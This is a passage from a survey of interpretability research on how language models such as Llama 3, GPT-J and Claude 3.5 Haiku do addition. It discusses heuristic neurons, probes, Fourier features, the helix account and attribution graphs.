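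*Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (Yan, 2026) found the same boundary with different tests. Yan swapped the vector at the last position between two three-digit sums. Up to layer 16 the swap never transferred the other sum's answer, and from layer 17 on it always did. Turning off all attention from layer 17 onward reduced accuracy to about zero, while turning it off from layer 18 onward left accuracy at 99.9% or higher. Yan counts layers from 1, so layer 17 here is Mamidanna and colleagues' layer 16, the last layer where they found attention was necessary.

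Mamidanna and colleagues' result depended on how they ablated the early layers. They tried four alternatives, such as keeping the original embeddings or letting each token attend only to itself and the start of the text, and none gave a faithfulness above zero. If they had used only one of these, they might have concluded that the positions must exchange information early on. Their averages keep the operator fixed, so the last position can receive it without attention in the early layers. This may be why they didn't need the head in layer 2 that reads the operator in Nikankin and colleagues' circuit.

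The arrangement is less tidy in GPT-J and Pythia, where Mamidanna and colleagues had to allow seven or eight layers of communication, and the reduced network still solved only 62% to 65% of the additions that the full model could solve. Even in Llama 3 8B, their reduced network got almost no word problems or Python programs right, although the full model solved over 99% of them. Naganna and colleagues found that many of the same late neurons are active for plain sums, code and word problems, so the parts missing from the reduced network may be the ones that extract the numbers from the text.

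Some attention heads also do more than move the input numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark sorted the 20 most important heads in GPT-J and found that 11 move the two numbers to the last position and five pass the sum on to the output. The other four do some of both, and only they could help with the addition.

Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis*, attribute a larger role to attention heads. They set each of the 1,024 heads in the original Llama-7B to zero in turn. Removing one head in layer 17 lowered accuracy on two-digit addition from 96.8% to 42.9%, and removing one in layer 14 lowered accuracy on division from 51.4% to 13.8%. They propose that these heads store one-digit facts such as 3+5=8, because the damage was similar for one-, two- and three-digit numbers and for sums with and without a carry. They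 also found that neurons favouring "8" and "eight" became much less active on "3+5=" when the head in layer 17 was removed. These results show that the head is necessary but not that it stores facts, because removing a head that only delivers one of the numbers would have the same effects, since the MLPs can't add a number they haven't received.

A model may develop this division of labour as it gets better at arithmetic. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* compared GPT-NeoX-20B, which adds well, with GPT-2 XL, which doesn't, and found a clear division only in GPT-NeoX-20B. But the two models differ in many ways besides arithmetic. Stolfo and colleagues made a better-controlled comparison by training Pythia 2.8B on problems with three numbers. Its accuracy rose to about 40%, and the share of the late MLPs rose from 13.5% to 24.7%.

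But a transformer can add without the arrangement found in Llama and GPT-J. *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) found that, in small transformers trained only on addition, patching attention usually changed the output digit more often than patching the feed-forward block. The main exception was the hundreds digit. The modular-addition networks in the previous section also left open how much of the computation attention does.

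### The bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues then investigated what the late MLPs do in Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, focusing mostly on Llama 3 8B. They trained simple classifiers to read the answer from the vectors at each position and layer. The classifiers succeeded only at the last position, and only from layer 16 on, so the researchers could concentrate on the MLPs in those layers.

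Within those MLPs, only a few neurons scored highly when patched individually. Keeping about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) and setting the rest to their averages was enough for high faithfulness. This comes to about 3,200 neurons across 16 layers for each operator.

Nikankin and colleagues report that roughly 45% of each operator's important neurons are unique to it. The figure comes from an average overlap of 54% between two operators, measured as the neurons they share divided by all the neurons in either set. Two sets of 3,200 with that overlap share about 2,240 neurons. So about 70% of the neurons that matter for addition would also matter for, say, subtraction, which is more than the 55% a reader would infer from "45% unique". *Modular Arithmetic* reports much less sharing between addition and subtraction in the same model, at most 20% of the top 100 neurons for any digit position. But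 it selected neurons by how well their activity distinguishes digit combinations, not by their effect on the answer, and its circuits included about 60% of the neurons in a layer. The size of an arithmetic circuit and its overlap with others depend heavily on how researchers select it.

To see what a neuron responds to, Nikankin and colleagues plotted its activity on a grid of all pairs of numbers from 0 to 300. To see what it contributes, they used the logit lens, which multiplies the vector the neuron adds to the residual stream by the model's output matrix to give a score, or logit, for each number. For subtraction, one neuron in layer 24 is active when the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. On "226-68=" it therefore raises the logit of the correct answer, 158, but also those of 157 and 171.

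They call such a neuron a heuristic, meaning a simple rule that narrows down the answer, and distinguish five types:

| Type | When the neuron is active | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | A number or the result lies in an interval | Result from 150 to 180 |
| Modulo | A number or the result leaves a certain remainder | Remainder 2 on division by 5 |
| Pattern | The digits fit a template | Result with 6 as its tens digit |
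| Identical operands | The two numbers are equal | Favours "0" in subtraction |
| Multi-result | The result is one of two to four values (division only) | 4, 5 or 7 |

Rules about the result are direct heuristics, because the neuron itself raises the logits of answers that fit the rule. Rules about one of the inputs are indirect heuristics. In these cases the neuron usually adds information for later layers to use, and the numbers whose logits it raises may look random.

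A program matched neurons to rules such as "the first number is even". For each neuron and rule, it counted the prompts that fit the rule (*k*), took the *k* prompts on which the neuron was most active, and calculated what share of them fit. For a direct heuristic, it first multiplied the activity on each prompt by the neuron's score for the right answer. A share of 0.6 or more counted as a match, and one neuron could match several rules. The program classified 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operator this way.

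Nikankin and colleagues had no true labels to check against, so they chose the 0.6 threshold by estimating the wrong matches by hand. This threshold is much stricter for some rules than for others. Half of all numbers are even, so a neuron that ignores evenness would score about 0.5 on that rule, just below the threshold. A neuron that ignores the last digit would score only 0.1 on "the first number ends in 8". The program also tries a great many ranges, remainders and templates on each neuron, which gives it many chances to find a match, so the 91% is weaker evidence than it looks. Its labels can also be imprecise. It assigned one subtraction neuron in layer 29 to results divisible by 8, but the ten numbers the neuron favours most, including 192, 384 and 288, are all divisible by 16.

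Better evidence comes from removing neurons. Nikankin and colleagues set all neurons of one heuristic to zero and tested 100 prompts that fit the heuristic and 100 that didn't. Accuracy usually fell more on the prompts that fit, where it dropped from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. They argue that it didn't collapse because each answer depends on several heuristics at once and because some neurons don't respond to every prompt that fits their heuristic. In a second test, they chose a prompt, identified the heuristics it fits and removed the neurons that matched those heuristics best. This reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons from other heuristics. So the labels, though rough, predict which neurons matter for a given sum.

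They also compared 50 prompts that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. The wrong answers had more matching neurons on average, which is evidence against the idea that the errors occur because too few rules cover those sums. The neurons' combined push towards the right answer was slightly weaker on the prompts that the model got wrong. But the difference and the sample were both small, and saying that the push was weak is close to restating that the model made an error.

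Pythia's developers published copies of the model from different stages of training, which let Nikankin and colleagues trace how the neurons developed. They studied copies from step 23,000, the first with good results, to step 143,000, the last. The final model's heuristics appeared gradually. At each stage, the heuristics that would last to the end of training accounted for an average of 79% of the effect of all heuristic neurons present. Removing the 25 best-matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage. The researchers found no sign of an earlier method that the heuristics replaced, unlike in the small network that first memorised its sums and later learned an algorithm, but one could have existed before step 23,000. Pythia is also a poor model for this purpose, since it gets few sums right and half of its division problems have the answer 0.

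### Rules of thumb or parts of an algorithm

Nikankin and colleagues conclude from these results that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many simple rules combined in no particular order, rather than with a robust algorithm or memorised answers. The evidence against memorisation is good, because most of the important neurons respond to large groups of sums and not to particular ones.

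The case that the model doesn't use an algorithm is much weaker, because an algorithm spread over many neurons would produce the same observations. For example, in small networks that add modulo 59 or 113, the neurons together carry out an algorithm. But someone who studied them one at a time would find rules about remainders, and removing a few would mainly hurt the sums that fit those neurons' rules.

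A few rules can also determine an answer exactly. If one group of neurons narrows a result to between 150 and 159 and another indicates that it ends in 8, the answer must be 158. A model that did this reliably for all numbers would have a correct method for subtraction, even if each neuron represented only an interval or a digit. Classifying neurons one by one doesn't show whether a model has such a method, because it doesn't test whether the rules fit together systematically.

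The direct heuristics also leave part of the subtraction unexplained. The prompt "226-68=" contains no number between 150 and 180, so a neuron that responds to results in that range must receive input that already depends on both 226 and 68 in the right way. Part of the subtraction therefore happens before or inside the neuron, and calling the neuron a range heuristic describes only the outcome of that step.

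The model's errors, which Nikankin and colleagues contrast with the robustness of a genuine algorithm, don't settle whether it uses one either. A network can implement an algorithm with imprecise weights and get some answers wrong, just as a person can make mistakes with the method taught in school.

Two later studies describe the same kind of neuron as part of a more orderly mechanism. *Modular Arithmetic* found groups of neurons in Llama 3 8B that each control one digit of the answer. When the researchers ran 347+231 with the units group's activity taken from 261+512, the model answered 573 instead of 578, replacing the last digit with the one from the other sum. Such a swap changed only the intended digit in 51% of cases for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. None of these sums required carrying, which would be a problem for a mechanism that handles each digit separately.

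Kantamneni and Tegmark, who argue for the Clock account, fitted the inputs of GPT-J's most important neurons with waves that repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers. The fitted values gave about 75% of the performance of the real ones. A wave that repeats every 2 numbers would match the rule "is even", and one that repeats every 10 could match "ends in 8", so many of the heuristics could reflect a few waves. But Nikankin and colleagues also found neurons for remainders on division by numbers such as 8, which none of these four waves would produce. Those neurons were in Llama and the waves in GPT-J, so the two models may differ.

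*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026), which studies how models compare measurements, points out that one model may use both heuristics and exact computation. De Varda and colleagues located circuits in 13 models, but say they can't infer what the units in a circuit compute just from knowing which units are in it.

Kantamneni and Tegmark report that the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 of GPT-J turn information about the two numbers into information about their sum, and that layers 19 to 27 turn this into an answer. But they could not isolate the operation that combines the two numbers, which the bag of heuristics also leaves unexplained.

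## Decoding how numbers are represented: probes, circles and the Clock account

Patching shows which components matter in a sum, but not what information they pass on. When GPT-J processes "36+59=", attention heads copy information about 36 to the last position. That information could represent 36 as a quantity, a pair of digits, a set of remainders or all of these, and the late MLPs would have to add differently for each. To find out, researchers train probes that read numbers from the residual stream and look for regular patterns in its vectors.

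### How a probe reads a number

A probe is a simple model that predicts some property of the input from a network's internal vectors. Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, used probes to read the size of numbers. They wrote 9,000 addition questions, a thousand for each length from two to ten digits, and ran them through Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 2. They saved the residual stream at every layer and then looked for the weighted sum of its entries that best matched the logarithm of the number:

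$$\min_{w,\,c}\ \sum_i \left(\log_2 x_i - h_i\cdot w - c\right)^2 + \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

Here *h* is the vector for question *i* and *x* is the number. The probe learns the weights *w* and the constant *c*, and the last term keeps the weights small. The language model doesn't change. Zhu and colleagues trained the probes on 80% of the questions and kept the rest for checking and testing.

The probes' predictions correlated strongly with the true numbers from the first layer on. But the numbers ranged from 10 to almost ten billion, so a probe that detected only how many digits a number has would explain about 99% of the variance in the logarithms. The probe for the first layer of Llama 2 7B did little more than that, giving numbers of the same length nearly the same value. By layer 10 the predictions followed the true values closely, but at every layer fewer than half of them came within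 1% of the true number. An error of 1% is far too large for exact addition, since for 5,678 it is about 57.

### Information that a model has but doesn't use

A flexible enough probe can succeed by memorising which label goes with which vector, because a network has a different vector for each token. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed checking for this with a control task, in which every word gets a random label and the researcher trains the same kind of probe to predict it. The network computes nothing that corresponds to the random labels, so the probe can learn them only by memorising. The paper defines a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

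Hewitt and Liang tested this on ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe identified parts of speech, such as noun or verb, with 97.2% accuracy and learned the random labels with 71.2%. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the linear one had a selectivity of 26.0 and the other only 4.5. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such a control task may be trivial and unlike natural language, because the best strategy is pure memorisation.

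With numbers, researchers can apply a stricter test by leaving some out of the training set. Memorising a label for each token doesn't help a probe predict numbers it wasn't trained on. Zhu and colleagues also ran a control task in which the probe had to predict a random number with as many digits as the two in the question. The probes did consistently better on the real numbers, so the vectors contain information about more than the number of digits.

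These checks still don't show that the model uses what the probe finds. In Llama 2 7B, probes could recover a number at its own tokens and at every later position. But when Zhu and colleagues patched Mistral's vectors at tokens outside the two numbers, the answer hardly changed unless they patched the last position.

Mistral also processes 5678 digit by digit, and at the third digit a probe can read the running value, 567. Zhu and colleagues replaced the vector at that digit with one from a run on 9999, where the running value is 999. The model's answer to 5678+1234 changed only from 6,912 to 6,932, as if the 7 alone had become a 9. So the model had the running value at that position but didn't use it there. Probes can also find the right answer in a model that then writes a wrong one, as a later section describes.

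To test for use, researchers move the vector along the direction that the probe reads and check whether the output follows:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

Zhu and colleagues shifted Mistral's vectors in the direction of a larger answer. This worked best in layers 14 to 19, where the model gave a larger answer 73% of the time. Given 2936+3519, for example, it answered 12,515 instead of 6,455. The direction therefore influences the answer. But any larger number counted as a success, so the experiment doesn't show that the model adds by moving an exact distance along a line.

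### A circle for each digit

*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) found that when Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had just one wrong digit. For 132+238+324+139, which is 833, the model is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 834. If it stored only the size of a number and added slightly inaccurately, its wrong answers would cluster around the right one.

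Levy and Geva therefore trained a separate probe for each digit. The probe turns the vector into a point on a plane, and its target for the digit *t* in base *b* is a point on a circle:

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi t}{b},\ \sin\frac{2\pi t}{b}\right)$$

In base 10 the digits lie 36 degrees apart on a circle, and the angle of the predicted point gives the digit. The probes were trained on 1,800 numbers and tested on 200 new ones. Averaged over all but the earliest layers, the base 10 probes got every digit right for 91% of the new numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. In most other bases the figure was no more than about 20%. The base 10 result is more surprising for Llama, which receives 375 as a single token, than for Mistral, which receives each digit as a separate token.

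When Levy and Geva instead placed whole numbers on a single circle with 2,000 points, the probe was right less than 1% of the time. Neighbouring numbers on that circle are only 0.18 degrees apart, so the failure rules out only a very precise encoding of size. This is consistent with Zhu and colleagues' results, because a model can encode a number's approximate size on a line and its exact digits on circles.

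Levy and Geva also tested whether Llama uses the circles. They reversed the vector along the two directions that a digit's probe reads, which moves the digit to the opposite side of its circle and so changes it by 5. They did this at layer 3 on prompts such as "375+0=", where reversing the tens digit should give 325. The model wrote exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, compared with 0.1% for a random replacement. About half of its answers came close. The circles therefore affect the answer, but the low success rate suggests that the model has other copies of the number or had already moved some of the information elsewhere.

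### Fourier features in pretrained models

A digit's circle is a special case of a Fourier feature, which places the number *n* at an angle of 360*n*/*T* degrees for some period *T*. On circles with four different periods, 17 has these positions:

| Period | Remainder of 17 | Angle | Cosine and sine | Numbers from 0 to 99 at the same point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 180° | −1.00, 0.00 | All odd numbers |
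| 5 | 2 | 144° | −0.81, 0.59 | Numbers ending in 2 or 7 |
| 10 | 7 | 252° | −0.31, −0.95 | Numbers ending in 7 |
| 100 | 17 | 61.2° | 0.48, 0.88 | Only 17 |

Only the circle with period 100 separates 17 from every other two-digit number, but 16 and 18 are just 3.6 degrees from 17 on it. The circle with period 10 helps, as a second circle does in the small networks, because 16 and 18 are 36 degrees from 17 there. The circle with period 100 differs slightly from Levy and Geva's circle for the tens digit, which puts 10 and 17 at the same point and jumps by 36 degrees between 19 and 20.

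In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found such waves in GPT-2 XL. They first trained the model further on sums of two numbers up to 260, until it got 99.7% of unseen sums right. They then measured how much each layer raised or lowered the logit of every number. On "Put together 15 and 93", the MLP in layer 33 favoured even numbers, and the one in layer 45 favoured numbers ending in 8. Most MLPs also favoured numbers near 108, the right answer. They call favouring numbers by parity or last digit "classification", and favouring numbers near the answer "approximation".

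Fast waves, with periods of about 10 or less, can classify, while slow waves can only approximate. Zhou and colleagues removed one or the other from the outputs of the attention layers, the MLPs or both, and measured the accuracy:

| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

Removing the slow waves from the MLPs caused errors of 10, 50 or 100, but the model still got the last digit right. When the fast waves were removed from attention, the errors were smaller than 6. Attention therefore plays a large part in computing the last digit in this model, whereas in GPT-J the MLPs do most of the calculation.

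The waves came from the model's original training on text. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL on addition from random weights, it showed no waves and reached only 94.4% accuracy, and its wrong answers were often off by one. The much smaller GPT-2 small, also trained from random weights, reached only 54%. But it got every test sum right in all five runs when they gave it a pretrained model's number embeddings and kept those fixed.

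### What widely different models share

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, looked for the same waves in transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, in models with other designs such as Mamba, and in the word vectors produced by two older methods, GloVe and FastText. In every case, the waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 stood out as spikes in a Fourier transform of the number embeddings. A Fourier transform of how often each number occurs in text had the same spikes, presumably because round numbers are common.

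A count of occurrences contains no circle from which a network could read a last digit, so a spike alone is weak evidence of one. Fu and colleagues prove that a strong wave is necessary for a linear probe to read remainders but not sufficient. In one of their examples, a single value represents each number from 0 to 999:

$$e(n) = 5\,(n \bmod 10) + B\,\lfloor n/10\rfloor$$

With *B*=0.03, numbers ending in 0 lie between 0 and 3, those ending in 1 between 5 and 8, and so on, so a linear probe can easily read the last digit. With *B*=31, the groups overlap. The value for 17 is 66, between the values for 20 and 21, and a linear probe does barely better than guessing. Yet the wave with period 10 is equally strong in both cases, because it depends only on each group's average, and the averages are 5 apart either way.

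Something similar happens in trained networks. Fu and colleagues trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network, on the same ten billion tokens of text. They scored the probes by

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/T}{1 - 1/T}$$

so that guessing gives 0% and a perfect probe 100%. The LSTM had a stronger wave with period 10 than the transformer, but its score for the last digit was near zero, while the transformer's was 85%. When they replaced every number in the transformer's training text with a random one, keeping the overall frequencies the same, the spikes remained but the score fell to zero. When they moved real sequences of numbers into unrelated text, it fell to 29%. To develop readable remainders, a model must therefore learn from the contexts in which numbers appear, beyond how common they are.

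Large pretrained models do have readable remainders, though not for the same divisors:

| Remainder on division by | GPT-2 | Llama 3 8B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 3 | −3.5% | 99.8% | 98.8% |
| 5 | 98.5% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| 7 | −9.4% | −10.2% | 84.4% |
| 8 | 36.9% | 54.5% | 95.4% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 100.0% | 99.9% |

These scores are for numbers that the probes were not trained on, so memorisation can't explain them. All three models represent a number's remainders when divided by 2, 5 and 10, which fit the decimal system. The larger models also represent remainders for other divisors, so circles with only periods 2, 5 and 10 leave out part of what a model like Llama represents.

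Fu and colleagues criticise earlier work, including studies by Nanda's and Zhou's teams, for inferring too much from spikes. That criticism is fair, but both teams also found that performance fell when they removed waves.

Training on addition alone produces readable remainders only under some conditions. In nine-digit addition with three-digit tokens, each output token is a sum modulo 1,000, and Fu and colleagues' models developed the circles every time. When each number fits in one token, the model doesn't have to work with remainders, and the outcome depended on the training method and the random starting weights. This may explain why GPT-2 XL showed no waves when Zhou and colleagues trained it from scratch, since their numbers were also single tokens. The base also affects the result. Models trained to add in base 15 developed readable remainders for 3, 5 and 15.

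### The helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark combined a line and several circles in one formula and tested it on GPT-J. They propose that the vector at the token for a number *a* is approximately

$$h_a = C\,B(a)^{T}, \qquad B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \ldots,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_k},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_k}\right]$$

With the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, *B*(*a*) is a list of nine values. For 17, these are 17 itself and the eight cosines and sines in the table above. The matrix *C*, which is the same for every number, turns the nine values into a vector with 4,096 entries. With only one circle, the formula places the numbers along a helix, like steps on a spiral staircase. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the version with four circles a generalised helix.

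They included the line because the vectors for 0 to 99 vary most along a direction that tracks the size of the number almost exactly. The pattern breaks sharply at 100, so GPT-J seems to represent three-digit numbers differently. They chose the periods 2, 5 and 10 because of spikes in a Fourier transform, although the spike at 2 appears when the transform covers 360 numbers and disappears when it covers 361. They added a period of 100 because the wave with that period was also strong and because people write numbers in base 10. To find *C*, they reduced the vectors to 100 dimensions and used linear regression.

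A good fit could still describe something that the model doesn't use, so they tested the helix by patching. They ran GPT-J on a sum with a different first number, such as 12+59, and replaced the vector at "12" with the formula's version of the vector for 36. If the formula captures what the model needs, the logit of 95 should rise. They compared the rise with that from the actual vector for 36 and from three other approximations. The table gives the average rise over 100 pairs of prompts, at the layer where it was largest, for addition and five other tasks:

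| Task | Actual vector | Helix | Circles only | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*+*b* | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| *a*−23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| *a* divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| *a*×1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of *a* on division by 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve *x*−*a*=0 for *x* | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

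Principal components are the directions in which the vectors vary most, so no other nine directions preserve more of the variation than the first nine components. The helix also has nine dimensions and preserves no more. But when GPT-J adds, the helix gives 86% of the effect of the actual vector, while the principal components give 73%. The helix therefore captures more of what GPT-J needs for adding. Leaving out the line reduces this effect only slightly, which suggests that the circles produce most of it.

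Kantamneni and Tegmark also ran the usual checks. Fitting the helix to 80% of the numbers and patching with the other 20% made no meaningful difference to the results. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit the numbers in any order. Removing the helix's dimensions from the vector damaged addition about as much as removing the whole vector. In their summary of the paper, they emphasise another test, in which they fitted a circle without the numbers ending in 3. The missing numbers still landed roughly where they belonged, with 93 between 89 and 95.

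The helix does worse than the principal components on three of the other tasks, which are dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving *x*−*a*=0. The equation is the most awkward case because GPT-J only has to copy *a*, yet the helix provides just 68% of the full effect. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that GPT-J's number vectors probably have more structure than the formula describes.

### From two helices to one

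For "36+59=", the Clock account describes four steps in GPT-J:

1. The vectors at "36" and "59" represent each number as a helix.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to "=".
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18, with some help from attention, turn them into the helix for 95.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 and a few attention heads turn that helix into logits.

The third step adds the two numbers' angles on each circle. With period 10, 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324. The total is 540 degrees, a full turn plus 180, and 180 is the angle for numbers ending in 5. With period 100, the angles are 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, which total 342, the angle for 95. All four periods divide 100, so 25 and 125 have the same angles on every circle. For sums above 99, the model needs the line or another wave, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found that many late neurons affect the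 logits in waves with a period of about 200.

To test the second step, they replaced the outputs of the 20 most important attention heads with helices for the two numbers, for their sum or for all three, depending on each head's role as described earlier. These heads had 84% of the effect of all 448, and the replacements kept almost 80% of the 20 heads' effect.

For the MLPs, they used path patching, which measures how much a component affects the logits directly rather than through later components. The outputs of MLPs 14 to 18 increasingly resemble the helix for the sum, and these MLPs act mostly through later components. From layer 19 on, the resemblance weakens and more of the effect goes directly to the logits. At some layers, the nine-dimensional helix for the sum reproduces the effect of the vector at "=" better than 27 principal components do.

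They then examined single neurons. With the 4,587 most important ones intact, about 1% of the total, and all others set to their averages, GPT-J still completed 80% of the prompts. They modelled the input to each of these neurons as

$$N(a,b)=\sum_{t\,\in\,\{a,\,b,\,a+b\}}\left[c_t\,t+\sum_{T\,\in\,\{2,5,10,100\}}c_{Tt}\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi}{T}(t-d_{Tt})\right)\right]$$

where the values of *c* set the strength of each term and the values of *d* shift the waves. This is the fit that gave about 75% of the performance of the real inputs. In layers 14 to 18 the terms in *a* and *b* dominate, and from layer 19 on the terms in *a*+*b* do, which fits the division between the third and fourth steps.

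The account also helps to explain GPT-J's mistakes. When it answers with a wrong number, the answer is 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. Answers that are 10 too low were not significantly more common in sums that require a carry, so forgotten carries don't seem to be the cause. Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute the errors to the fourth step. The final logits usually rise and fall with a period of 10, so numbers 10 away from the right answer also get high scores. The logits also tend to be slightly higher for smaller numbers, which would explain why answers that are too low are more common.

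Adding positions on a line seems simpler than rotating points on circles, but it doesn't explain GPT-J's accuracy. A straight line fits GPT-J's vectors for 0 to 99 almost perfectly, with an *R*² of 0.997. Yet adding numbers by their positions on this line got less than 20% of the sums with answers up to 100 right, while GPT-J got more than 80%, because even tiny deviations from the line could turn one answer into its neighbour. Levy and Geva suggest that representing digits on circles avoids this problem: an error of 1% turns 120 into 121 on a line but is too small to change any single digit on a circle.

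### Whether GPT-J adds by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the operation that turns two helices into one. They suspect that the MLPs use the Clock algorithm's identities for the cosine and sine of a sum. The formula for the neurons doesn't identify the operation, because it already includes *a*+*b*.

If GPT-J represents every number as a helix, it would probably represent 95 as a helix even if it had looked the answer up in a table. The helix for the sum therefore shows only the form of the result, though Kantamneni and Tegmark treat it as compelling evidence that all three of their models use the Clock algorithm. The inputs to the neurons in layers 14 to 18 are better evidence, since they show that the calculation starts from waves in the two numbers. These waves are consistent with the Clock algorithm, but also with the Pizza algorithm or a collection of heuristic neurons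 that each respond to certain remainders.

Kantamneni and Tegmark partly concede this, noting that even one-layer networks can add in more than one way and that the Clock algorithm may be only one of several methods a language model combines. Their results for Llama 3.1 8B support this caution. The helix works well there for the input numbers, but the helix for the sum has much less effect than in GPT-J or Pythia. They suspect that Llama's more complicated MLPs allow other methods. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) has since isolated 28 neurons in that model that write Fourier features with different periods.

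The evidence is weaker still for Gemma 4 12B, where Fourier features account for less than half of the causal effect. Juan and colleagues also tried to steer models to a chosen answer by changing the Fourier features directly. The intended number became the top prediction in 52% of attempts in Llama 3.1 8B, but in only about 5% in Gemma 4 12B, which is close to chance, at all the layers and positions they tried. Kantamneni and Tegmark had expected an earlier Gemma model to need additional algorithms, because it has to assemble each number from its digits first.

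## Tracing one sum step by step: 36+59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Kantamneni and Tegmark started from a hypothesis about circles and tested whether GPT-J fits it. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method that assumes nothing about numbers and traces how a model gets from one prompt to one answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. Both papers use 36+59 as an example.

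### Replacing the MLPs with features

Single neurons are hard to use for such a trace because many respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it has to spread each concept over many neurons. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLPs using many more units, which they call features. Only a few features are active at a time, which makes each one more likely to stand for a single recognisable property, such as "ends in 6".

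A feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. If *x* is the residual stream at layer *ℓ*, the activities *a* of the features there and the imitated MLP output *ŷ* are

$$a^{\ell}=\mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\rm enc}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\right),\qquad \hat y^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'\le\ell}W_{\rm dec}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU keeps a value if it exceeds the feature's threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Training minimises the squared difference between the imitated and real outputs, plus a penalty for active features. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

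### From features to a graph

Substituting the features for the MLPs gives a replacement model. It copies the original imperfectly, so for the prompt under study Ameisen and colleagues add the missing part of each MLP output back as a constant, called an error node. They also freeze the attention patterns, so each head weighs the positions exactly as it did when the original model read this prompt. With these corrections, the replacement model gives the same output as the original on that prompt.

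Freezing attention also makes the interactions between features simple. The input to each feature is now a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, token embeddings and error nodes. A source feature *s* contributes to a later feature *t* the amount

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where the weight *w* covers every route from *s* to *t* that doesn't pass through another feature. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature has a threshold of 1 and receives 0.7 from "the first number ends in 6", 0.6 from "add a number ending in 9" and −0.1 from everything else. The total is 1.2, so the feature is active. Without either of the first two contributions it would be inactive.

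An attribution graph is a diagram of these contributions, from the prompt's tokens to the answer. Even a short prompt can produce millions of contributions, so a program keeps those with the most influence on the answer. This typically removes nine tenths of the features and error nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. The researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

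Because attention is frozen, the graph shows what information the heads carried from "36" and "59" to "=" but not why they attended to those positions. It would also leave out any arithmetic that heads do by attending differently depending on the numbers, as two heads seemed to do in Nanda and colleagues' small network. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring such graphs, now offers a version that includes attention, made by the group OpenMOSS for the open model Qwen3-1.7B.

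### One feature over 10,000 sums

Researchers normally label a feature by reading the passages of text on which it is most active. For addition, Ameisen and colleagues instead ran Haiku on all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: *a*+*b*=" with numbers from 0 to 99, all of which it answers correctly. They then plotted the feature's activity at "=" on a grid with one cell for each sum. This grid, which they call an operand plot, describes the feature completely for two-digit addition.

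The shape of the plot shows what kind of condition the feature responds to:

| Type of feature | Pattern in the plot | Example of a condition | Sums that meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add-function | Horizontal or vertical stripes | Either number ends in 9 | 1,900 |
| Lookup | A grid of points or patches | One number ends in 6, the other in 9 | 200 |
| Sum | Diagonal lines | The sum ends in 5 | 1,000 |

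The operand plots led the researchers to correct several feature labels. From text examples alone, they had labeled a lookup feature for 6+9 as a feature for sums ending in 5, because a number ending in 5 usually followed. The operand plot showed that this label was wrong, since 37+58 also ends in 5 but doesn't activate the feature. The researchers point out that features for vaguer subjects, such as harmful requests, can't be checked against a grid like this.

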